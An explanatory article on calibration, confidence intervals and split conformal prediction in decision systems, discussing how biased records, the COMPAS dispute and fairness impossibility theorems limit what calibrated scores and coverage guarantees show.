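# Biased Calibration Data and the Limits of Confidence Intervals in Discriminatory Decision Systems

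## What do calibration and confidence intervals promise?

Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets treatment, credit, a job or release from custody. Many of these models score people and also express the uncertainty of a prediction as a probability, a range of values or a short list of possible answers. Developers tune and check these uncertainty estimates against records of what happened to earlier patients, borrowers, employees or defendants. Past discrimination can distort those records, which then distorts both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates.

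Suppose a typical hospital has too few places in its home-nursing programme. A model gives each patient a score, such as a 30% chance of an emergency admission within the year. It also forecasts how many days of hospital care the patient will need, such as 12, with a range from 5 to 19. Staff offer places to patients with high numbers and manually review patients whose range is wide. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes similar clinical uses, with cut-offs for immediate action, further tests or monitoring only. It also notes that FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, requires calibrated uncertainty from medical models.

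A year later the hospital's database shows whether each patient had an emergency admission and how many days of care the hospital billed. These are the recorded outcomes, written Y. But the programme's purpose depends on how much care each patient needed, which is the intended outcome, written Y*. The two often agree, but they differ when a sick patient cannot get to the hospital, or when a doctor does not believe her and sends her home, because her need is high and her billed days are few. If such gaps affect one group more than another, the data have label bias.

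Every method in this section uses Y because Y is what the database contains. A valid interval for the outcome the hospital recorded can therefore be wrong for the outcome that matters.

### Calibrated scores

A score is calibrated if a share s of the people who receive the value s have the outcome. Suppose ten patients receive a score of 30%. The score was calibrated at that value if three of them have an emergency admission on record by the end of the year, and far too low if six do. A real check needs many more patients, because luck plays a large part in a group of ten. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) write the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X) in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Here X is what the hospital knows about a patient, f(X) is the score, and Y = 1 means the database shows an admission.

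Calibration is a weaker condition than it sounds, because a model can meet it without distinguishing between people. For the same ten patients, a rival model might give five a 60% chance of admission and the other five 0%, with all three admissions among the first five. Both models are calibrated, but only the rival helps anyone choose between patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns everyone the overall rate, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to tell people apart.

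Developers often add a correction after training to bring a score closer to calibration. In the simplest version, binning, they take patients who were not in the training data, sort them into bands by score, and replace the scores in each band with the share of its patients who had the outcome according to the database. If the database records an admission for 27% of the patients in the band from 20% to 40%, every later patient who scores in that band gets a corrected score of 27%.

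Bands are also used to check calibration, but errors within a band can cancel out. Suppose a band contains equal numbers of patients with scores of 25% and 35%, and their true rates are 10% and 50% respectively. The average score and the average rate are both 30%, so the check detects no error. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a model whose average calibration error is one half when measured score by score, but arbitrarily close to zero when measured with two bands.

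### A range for a rate and a range for a person

Suppose the hospital wants to know the admission rate among patients of a certain kind. It samples 100 of them at random and finds that 30 were admitted. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.09, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 39%.

A confidence interval is a range, computed from a sample, that is meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity (here the rate) in a stated share of repeated samples. If the hospital repeatedly drew a fresh hundred patients and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains it or does not. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) note in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. This condition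 matters a good deal for biased records because the assumptions the paper lists include random selection of the people observed and random loss of the people who drop out.

The condition still applies with a larger sample. With 3,000 admissions among 10,000 patients, the margin of error shrinks to 0.9 percentage points, but the interval narrows around the rate of recorded admissions, however well or poorly that rate reflects patients' need.

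A patient who asks about her own coming year needs a different kind of range, called a prediction interval, which is meant to contain one new person's outcome with a stated probability. When the outcome is a category, the equivalent is a prediction set, a list of possible answers such as "admitted", "not admitted" or both. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the outcome.

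In *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) compute both kinds of interval from sixteen measurements of the iron content of a powdered ore that laboratories use as a reference material. The average is 67.10%. The 95% confidence interval for the mean over all units of the material runs from 66.85% to 67.35%. The 95% prediction interval for the single unit that a customer receives runs from 66.07% to 68.14%, about four times as wide. If s is the standard deviation of the measurements and m is their number, the margin for the mean is 2.131 × s/√m, and the margin for one unit is 2.131 × s × √(1 + 1/m). More measurements would drive the margin for the mean toward zero, but the margin for one unit would level off near twice s, because single values vary no matter how well the average is known.

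The hospital's patient is in the same position as the customer, and even professionals can misread what a confidence interval means for them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and teachers of methodology. They found that people often read a confidence interval as a forecast of future outcomes. It is a poor forecast even of the next study's estimate. According to Greenland and colleagues, even under ideal conditions a 95% interval contains the estimate from a second, equally precise study only 83% of the time.

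### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The iron-ore formulas assume a bell-shaped distribution, which nobody would assume of days in hospital. Conformal prediction does without that assumption. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s, and the version in common use, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. It turns the output of any model into a prediction interval or set as follows, for a target coverage of 1 − α:

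1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. Take n other cases with recorded outcomes, the calibration set, and compute the size of the model's error on each, |Y − f(X)|.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new person, report the model's prediction plus and minus that error.

Suppose the calibration set has nine patients, and the model's forecasts for them missed by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 days. The hospital wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2 and k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest error is 7 days. A new patient with a forecast of 12 days therefore gets an interval of 12 ± 7 days, the 5 to 19 days in the opening example.

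For 90% coverage, k would be 9 and the half-width 9 days. For 95%, k would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but the list has only nine errors, so the method returns an infinitely wide range. This is correct because, without further assumptions, a finite range with 95% coverage requires at least nineteen cases.

If the new patient's outcome were already known, her error would join the other nine, making ten. If nothing sets her apart from the calibration patients except that she came last, her error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. The range of ±7 contains her outcome when her error is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine. This happens when her error is among the eight smallest of the ten, so the chance that the range contains her outcome is 8/10.

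In general, the chance is k/(n + 1) if no two errors tie, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, and ties can only raise it. Because k is rounded up, the chance is always at least 1 − α. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method does not achieve its coverage by making the ranges needlessly wide.

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. If the forecasts were twice as far off, the calibration errors and the width of the range would both double, but the coverage would stay the same. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even if the error measure is random noise, the sets reach their stated coverage, although they are useless.

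For a yes-or-no or multiple-choice outcome, the error measure is often one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The prediction set then lists every answer with a high enough probability. Kladny and colleagues show such a set for an image of colon tissue. It contains the correct answer, "normal colon mucosa", and an incorrect one, "cancer-associated stroma".

### What exchangeability assumes

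The proof depends entirely on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new patient from the calibration patients. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the calibration cases and new cases would not change their joint distribution. It is weaker than assuming independent draws from a single source. A hospital can guarantee exchangeability by pooling all of last year's patients and randomly splitting them into calibration and test cases. That guarantee does not extend to patients at a clinic it later opens in a town with a different population.

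A developer can also lose the guarantee even when the patients are exchangeable. This happens if they try two models on the calibration set and keep the one that errs less, because that choice favours small calibration errors without reducing the new patient's error.

The pairs that must be exchangeable each consist of a person's details and a recorded outcome. If the hospital under-records the care that some patients need in the same way for calibration patients and new ones, the pairs are still exchangeable, so the 80% guarantee holds in full for Y, the recorded outcome.

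### An average over people and over calibration sets

The guarantee applies to marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over the whole population. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate its weakness with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets contain the outcome for everyone in the large group and no one in the small one, coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible kind of person in general without further assumptions about the data.

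The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. A different nine patients would have produced different errors and a different interval width. Stoudt and colleagues show the effect with seven simulated values, which divide the number line into eight gaps. The next value has a 12.5% chance of landing in any given gap, averaged over all possible samples of seven. For the seven values they drew, the chances ranged from 1.3% to 27.8%.

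Conformal prediction has an exact formula for the size of this effect. If cases are independent draws and errors do not tie, a calibration set's true coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. In the worked example these are 8 and 2. The mean is the intended 80%, but the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and about one calibration set in five gives true coverage below 70%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At a 90% target with 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical coverage between 88% and 92%.

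Kladny and colleagues object that a guarantee of average coverage across many calibration sets offers little reassurance to hospitals, which calibrate once, or rarely, and then use the result on many patients. They trained a model on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, then repeatedly calibrated it for 90% coverage using small sets of different sizes. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, but with 200 images per set, none did.

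Nothing had gone wrong in the small sets. With ten cases and a 90% target, k is 10, so the cut-off is the largest of the ten errors. It falls below the 85th percentile of all errors only if all ten errors do, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The objection is a fair warning against tiny calibration sets, but it matters much less once a hospital has a thousand cases.

### What the promise leaves out

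A larger calibration set does not fix problems that the guarantee doesn't cover. The ranking argument holds whether or not the hospital recorded the outcome correctly. Kladny and colleagues describe a clinical workflow that starts with data experts have labelled reliably, but the labels in a billing database may be unreliable. If their errors differ systematically between groups, the interval will reflect that bias.

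For the argument to hold, every calibration case must also have a known outcome, and those cases must resemble the people the model will score. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, a problem called selective labels.

Marginal coverage also does not imply even coverage across groups. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states coverage of at least 1 − α within each group as a separate requirement. A single cut-off computed from everyone's pooled errors may not meet it.

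## Can a score be calibrated in every group and still be unfair?

Calibration within groups is the counterpart, for scores, of coverage within each group. A score is calibrated within groups if P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g. A score of 70% then corresponds to a 70% outcome rate in every group, but this is a weak safeguard against discrimination, even when the records are unbiased. Suppose the database is right about everyone, so that the recorded outcome Y and the intended outcome Y* are the same.

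### A calibrated way to redline

A lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 50 applicants have steady incomes, and 90% of them would repay a loan. The other 50 have irregular incomes, and 50% of them would repay. For group A the lender checks incomes and gives scores of 90% and 50%. For group B it checks only the neighbourhood, where 70% of borrowers repay, so everyone scores 70%. It lends to anyone who scores at least 80%.

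| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| A | 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 70% | 100 | 70 | 0 |

In every row the score matches the share who would repay, so the scores are calibrated in both groups. But the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B, where 50 applicants are just as reliable as the 50 approved in group A. More data on B's neighbourhood would not expose the problem, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the correct repayment rate of 70%.

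*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets out this argument in full and compares the strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) credits an earlier version to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). The bank in the 2018 paper is harder to catch than the lender above because it scores every applicant by the same rule, using only their postal district. Suppose 85% of borrowers repay in the north of a city and 70% in the south, whichever group they belong to, and most of group B lives in the south. With a cut-off of 80%, the bank lends to everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south, including people who would have qualified on their income and credit history.

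Because the bank loses money this way, Corbett-Davies and Goel class the policy as taste-based discrimination, economist Gary Becker's term for giving up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. Becker's definition does not require malice, and a developer who leaves important predictors out of a model through inexperience can do the same harm.

### Why averaging preserves calibration

Let r be an applicant's chance of repaying given everything the lender could find out, and let Z be the coarser information the lender chooses to use, such as the neighbourhood. If the lender scores each applicant with the average of r among people who share the same Z, the score equals the share of those people who repay by construction. That is, s = E[r | Z] = E[Y | Z], so E[Y | s] = s. The score is therefore calibrated however much information the lender discards. It is also calibrated within each group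 if the lender averages within the group or if both groups repay at the same rate for each value of Z.

The effect of averaging on a group depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 60% instead of 80%, the lender above would approve everyone in group B but only half of group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a court that favours white defendants in the same way, by giving all of them the average white defendant's score. If the average white defendant is low-risk, none of them is detained.

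*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* points out that an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot catch this. The table above would look exactly the same if every applicant in group B really had a 70% chance of repaying. To tell the difference, the auditor would have to know that incomes were available to check.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that, under reasonable conditions, a model's departure from group calibration is bounded by a function of its excess risk, which is how much worse its predictions are than those of the best possible score. A developer who trains for accuracy alone therefore tends to get group calibration as well. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts calibration as the test of fairness in an application should be comfortable with unconstrained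 machine learning there.

The bound does not hold in reverse, so a calibrated score can still be inaccurate. The lender's 70% has zero calibration error, but it is off by 20 percentage points for every applicant in group B, which is an excess squared error of 0.04.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute over calibration is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire does not ask about race. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For the ProPublica investigation *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there and checked who faced new charges within two years.

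Their article opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours scored 8, and a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was serving eight years for another theft. A single pair like this is weak evidence, because a tool with this level of accuracy often ranks two people in the wrong order. By one estimate, when one defendant who was rearrested and one who wasn't were picked at random, the rearrested defendant had the higher score only 71% of the time.

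The error rates provide stronger evidence. A false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom a tool flags, and a false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats medium and high scores as flags, and finds that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged.

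Northpointe, the developer, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. This property is called predictive parity, and it means that the share of flagged people who have the outcome, or the positive predictive value, is the same in each group. The reply based on calibration itself came from outside the company in September 2016, when Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp compared rearrest rates at each level of risk in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

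| | Black defendants | White defendants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% | ProPublica |
| Rearrested, among low scores | 35% | 29% | Flores and colleagues |
| Rearrested, among medium scores | 56% | 53% | Flores and colleagues |
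| Rearrested, among high scores | 75% | 73% | Flores and colleagues |

Flores and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how scores related to rearrest. The small gaps they did find were in the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint, since black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants at the same risk level. The rates differed more for violent offences, with 47% of black and 38% of white defendants in the high band rearrested. Both Flores and ProPublica used arrests to measure reoffending, and arrests may be biased, but that is a separate problem.

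Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica should not have grouped medium scores with high ones, but separating them does not remove the disparity in error rates. When they flagged only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between the rates grew. Both sides calculated correctly, and their results could hardly have come out any other way.

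### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to differences in base rates. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, and FPR, FNR and PPV are the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value.

1. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N people.
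2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because a share PPV of all flags are correct. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags.
3. The group has (1 − p) × N people without the outcome. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% in the first and 30% in the second. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. These make up 60% of its flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of 300 and wrongly flags 120 of 700, a false positive rate of about 17%. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to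 be flagged in the first group as in the second.

The formula shows how much of the COMPAS gap the difference in base rates can produce alone. If the tool had given white defendants the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of the actual 23%, compared with 45% for black defendants.

Being wrongly flagged harms a defendant, whatever the explanation. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the added length times the gap in false positive rates. If each flag added one year, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who would not have been rearrested would receive penalties about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts.

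Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar conclusion for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, and its average should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome and also among people who do not. They proved that a score, whether assigned by a person or by software, can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

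*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents the following short proof geometrically. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. Let u be the average score of people without the outcome, and v the average distance below 100% of people with it. Then p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u = p, which simplifies to v = u × (1 − p)/p. If one group has a base rate of 50% and the other 30%, v equals u in the first group and is 2.33 times u in the second. Balance requires both groups to have the same u and the same v, which is possible only if u = v = 0, meaning perfect prediction.

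Equal base rates make balance possible but do not ensure it. In the lending example, groups A and B both repay at 70%, but among people who would repay, the lender's scores average 76% in A and 70% in B.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration within groups is compatible with equal error rates at a single cut-off, even when base rates differ. Take one group of 100 in which half the people score 80% and half score 20%, and another of 90 in which 36 people score 67% and 54 score 11%. If both sets of scores are calibrated, the base rates are 50% and 33%, and with a cut-off of 50% the false positive and false negative rates are 20% in both groups. Chouldechova's formula still holds, because a flag is right 80% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions still fail, because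 people without the outcome have an average score of 32% in the first group and 22% in the second. So calibration does not force unequal error rates at every cut-off, but it does when predictive values are also equal, as they nearly were for COMPAS.

### The cost of equal error rates

Pleiss and colleagues found that a developer can keep a score calibrated in every group while meeting one constraint on errors. For example, the developer can equalise across groups the average score of people without the outcome, or a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, but not both kinds separately. Even one constraint is impossible to meet if one group's predictions are so poor that the other group's could match them only by being worse than giving everyone in that other group its average score.

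Where it is feasible, the best solution is for the developer to pick random members of the group that the model predicts better and replace their scores with the group's average. Suppose people without the outcome have an average score of 30% in one group and 20% in another, and the second group's base rate is 40%. Giving a random half of the second group a flat 40% raises its 20% average to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%, which matches the first. The scores stay calibrated for the same reason they did under redlining, which is that the developer has averaged over information it could have used. Nobody in the first group gets a better prediction. Pleiss and colleagues call the method unsatisfactory, especially in medicine and criminal justice, and suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

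Corbett-Davies and Goel ran a similar exercise on the Broward County data for violent offences, with a detention cut-off of 25%. They merged ever larger sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave each set its average score. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal only when the probability of ranking a random pair of black defendants correctly had fallen from 76% to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The black defendants detained under these scores would be there through bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest.

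Using different cut-offs for different groups would equalise error rates and leave the scores calibrated, but this has a drawback too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues assume that detaining someone is a loss equal to the benefit of preventing c violent crimes. Detaining a person with risk r then has an average net benefit of r − c, so the best rule for public safety is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever their group. If c is 0.25, that rule sets the cut-off at 25% for everyone, whereas equalising false positive rates in Broward County requires cut-offs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other.

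Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single cut-off applied to the best available estimate of each person's risk. This rule would have stopped the redlining lender, who had a single cut-off but not the best available estimates. They also give a reason to distrust false positive rates as a measure of how a group is faring. Suppose a court detains 40 of 100 defendants who would not reoffend. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences, and the court sees and releases another 100 defendants who would not reoffend. The false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%, although policing has become harsher and the court has not released anyone it would have detained before.

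Their preferred rule assumes, as they acknowledge, that errors are about equally harmful for everyone and that decisions about one person don't much affect others. They concede, for example, that detention could do more damage in one community than in another, which might justify different cut-offs.

### Does calibration survive as a test of fairness?

The impossibility theorems present a dilemma only if all the conflicting criteria matter. The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that one of them, equality of false positive rates, does not track anything about fairness. Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness.

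Hedden's argument uses coins. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reports the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm doesn't use the room, so Hedden holds that it is perfectly fair. Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room has 10 heads among 20 people.

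The false positive rate is 3 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B, and the false negative rate is 1 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B. Flags are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. The only difference between the rooms is that the chances of heads for room A's coins are further from 0.5, which makes the coins easier to predict. Even though the base rates are equal, every criterion on Hedden's list fails except calibration within groups. Hedden argues that fairness does not require a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate.

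This is a good argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of unfairness, but not for ignoring the gap. Error rates reveal the redlining lender's unfairness. Although the two groups have equal base rates, the lender refuses 36% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid and 100% of those in group B. The lender differs from the coin case because it never looked at B's incomes, whereas the coin labels hold everything there is to know about the coins. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness, and he thinks calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair.

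One criticism is that the coin example leaves out what makes predictions about people morally difficult. Eleonora Viganò and three co-authors make this criticism in a paper summarised by Hertweck (2023) in *People are not coins*. They argue that, in the words of the title, "morally distinct types of predictions" call for different fairness constraints. Hedden anticipates part of this. He grants that race, unlike room membership, has a history of oppression behind it and influences both the features a model uses and the behaviour it predicts. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. That is right for a criterion meant to hold everywhere, but it does not answer the narrower claim that equal error rates matter where past injustice shaped the groups' circumstances.

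Other critics doubt that calibration is even necessary for fairness. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not. The difference depends on how the scores affect people's interests. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that nobody ordinarily applies the calibration test to human decisions such as hiring. If an interviewer's "strong candidate" turns out well 80% of the time for one group and 75% for another, few people would conclude from this alone that the interviewer was unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no obvious reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

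Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that a score should have the same evidential value whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024) attacks this idea, which she calls the Same Meaning picture, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Everyone belongs to many groups, and calibration by race does not show whether a score is calibrated for the others. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women who scored seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%. A judge who relied on the racial comparison would take a seven to mean the same risk for a black woman and a white man.

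Checking both race and sex would not be enough either. Suppose 40 people score 50%, ten from each combination of two races and two sexes. The number in each group who reoffend is as follows.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Race 2 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Total | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

The score is calibrated by race and by sex, but miscalibrated for all four combinations of the two. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For any imperfect score, someone can define a group that consists of just the people it gets wrong, and the score will be miscalibrated for that group.

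In probability theory, the reference class problem is the problem of choosing which group's rate applies to an individual. An applicant from group B with a steady income might live in a neighbourhood where 70% of people repay and be in an income bracket where 90% do. Both rates are accurate. Calibration within group B supports the 70% figure, but it gives no reason to judge the applicant by neighbourhood rather than income. Hu objects that defenders of calibration assume an answer to this problem without arguing for it.

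Hedden could make the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average. Hu replies that this still assumes the chosen groups are the ones that matter for the individual. Her argument shows that calibration by race does not protect each person from a misleading score. Checking calibration is still useful, though, because a failure points to information that the score has left out. The remedy for women in Broward County was already known. Northpointe had a separate test for them, which the county did not use, and Wisconsin adopted sex-specific risk tools. Multicalibration extends this remedy by requiring calibration across a large family of overlapping groups at once, but someone still has to decide which groups to include.

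## How does past discrimination get into an uncertainty interval?

Multicalibration, like every check that researchers ran on COMPAS, compares scores with recorded outcomes. If police, doctors or managers discriminated when they produced the records, a score or an interval can pass such a check and still be wrong about the outcome it was meant to predict.

An interval's width depends on scatter, which is how far recorded outcomes fall from their average or from a model's forecasts. The margin of error for a rate and the cut-off in split conformal prediction both measure this scatter. If an error pushes all of a group's records in the same direction, the average and the forecasts move with them. The scatter doesn't increase, so the interval shifts without widening and still contains the recorded outcome as often as it should.

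### More data around the wrong rate

The hospital that found 30 emergency admissions among 100 patients had a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 39%. Suppose that 45% of such patients have an emergency that calls for admission, but a third of those are never admitted. The database then shows a rate of 0.45 × 2/3 = 30%.

The interval is fine as a statement about admissions but nearly useless as one about emergencies, because in repeated samples of 100 patients only about 12% of the intervals would reach 45%. Collecting a hundred times as much data makes the hospital look much more certain of the wrong answer. With 10,000 patients, the interval narrows to between 29.1% and 30.9%, and the chance that it contains 45% is practically zero.

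A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, which comes from which patients happened to be in the sample. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, from a typical 4.6 points with 100 patients to 0.46 with 10,000. Systematic error is the part that would remain if the hospital counted every patient, and it stays at 15 points. The typical combined error is therefore √(4.6² + 15²) = 15.7 points with 100 patients, and it falls only to 15.0 points with 10,000.

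The missing emergencies even make the interval slightly narrower. With complete records on 100 patients, the margin would be about 9.8 points instead of 9.0, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is close to 50%.

### Calibrated scores from unequal policing

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 released defendants. In each group 300 people reoffend, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and 80% of those in group B, so the court's database shows 150 rearrests in A and 240 in B. A model trained on these records with group membership as its only input scores everyone in A at 15% and everyone in B at 24%.

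Both scores are calibrated to the records, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two recorded rates (13% to 17% and 21% to 27%) do not overlap. The difference is highly statistically significant, although the groups reoffend at the same rate. With a cut-off of 20%, the court would detain all of group B and none of group A.

If police arrest the same share of offenders at every level of risk within each group, the true risk is the score divided by that share. A score of 24% would then mean a 48% risk in group A and a 30% risk in group B.

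Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, describe arrest data in the same way. Suppose police make no false arrests but fail to arrest a share γ of reoffenders with a given set of characteristics. Then P(Y = 1) = (1 − γ) × P(Y* = 1) for people with those characteristics. The bias comes from differences in γ between groups, and the size of these differences depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

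They also considered what the COMPAS figures would be if black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended at the same rate and arrests had missed some of the white reoffenders. Those missed would have to make up 12% of all white defendants. If COMPAS had flagged them as often as it flagged white defendants who were rearrested, then by their formulas a flag would have been correct for about 77% of flagged white defendants and 63% of flagged black defendants, instead of 59% and 63%. The false positive rate for white defendants would have been 16% instead of 23%, even further below the 45% for black defendants. Nobody knows whether the two groups reoffend equally often. But the predictive parity that Northpointe cited in its defence is for rearrest, and moderate label bias would be enough to eliminate it for reoffending.

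Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, that calibration and equal error rates are both calculated as if the recorded labels were true. They add that researchers often acknowledge that the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

### A 90% interval that covers need 56% of the time

The same thing happens to a prediction interval. Suppose the hospital's database records 3 fewer days of care than each patient in group B needs, and is accurate for group A. The model trains on these records and can distinguish the two groups, so its forecasts for group B are close to the recorded number of days, about 3 days below what those patients need.

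Let e be the difference between a patient's recorded days and the forecast f. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 days in both groups. Ninety per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% interval is f ± 3.29 days. For a patient in group B:

1. Her recorded days are Y = f + e.
2. Her need is Y* = Y + 3 = f + 3 + e.
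3. The interval contains her need if 3 + e lies between −3.29 and 3.29, so e must lie between −6.29 and 0.29.
4. In standard deviations, that is from −3.15 to 0.15. The normal distribution puts 56% of its probability there.

When a group B patient's need falls outside the interval, it is almost always above the upper end. A doctor who plans for the upper end to be careful would still provide too little care for 44% of group B.

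A more accurate model makes this worse. If the standard deviation falls to 1 day, the interval shrinks to f ± 1.645, and e has to lie between −4.645 and −1.355, which has only a 9% chance of happening.

| | Standard deviation of 2 days | Standard deviation of 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | f ± 3.29 | f ± 1.645 |
| Coverage of recorded days, both groups | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage of need, group A | 90% | 90% |
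| Coverage of need, group B | 56% | 9% |

Calibrating group B separately, using only its own patients' errors, does not solve the problem. Each error Y − f is just e, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the cut-off is again 3.29 days, apart from sampling error. The missing 3 days do not appear in any of the errors, because they are missing from Y and the model has learned to leave them out of f.

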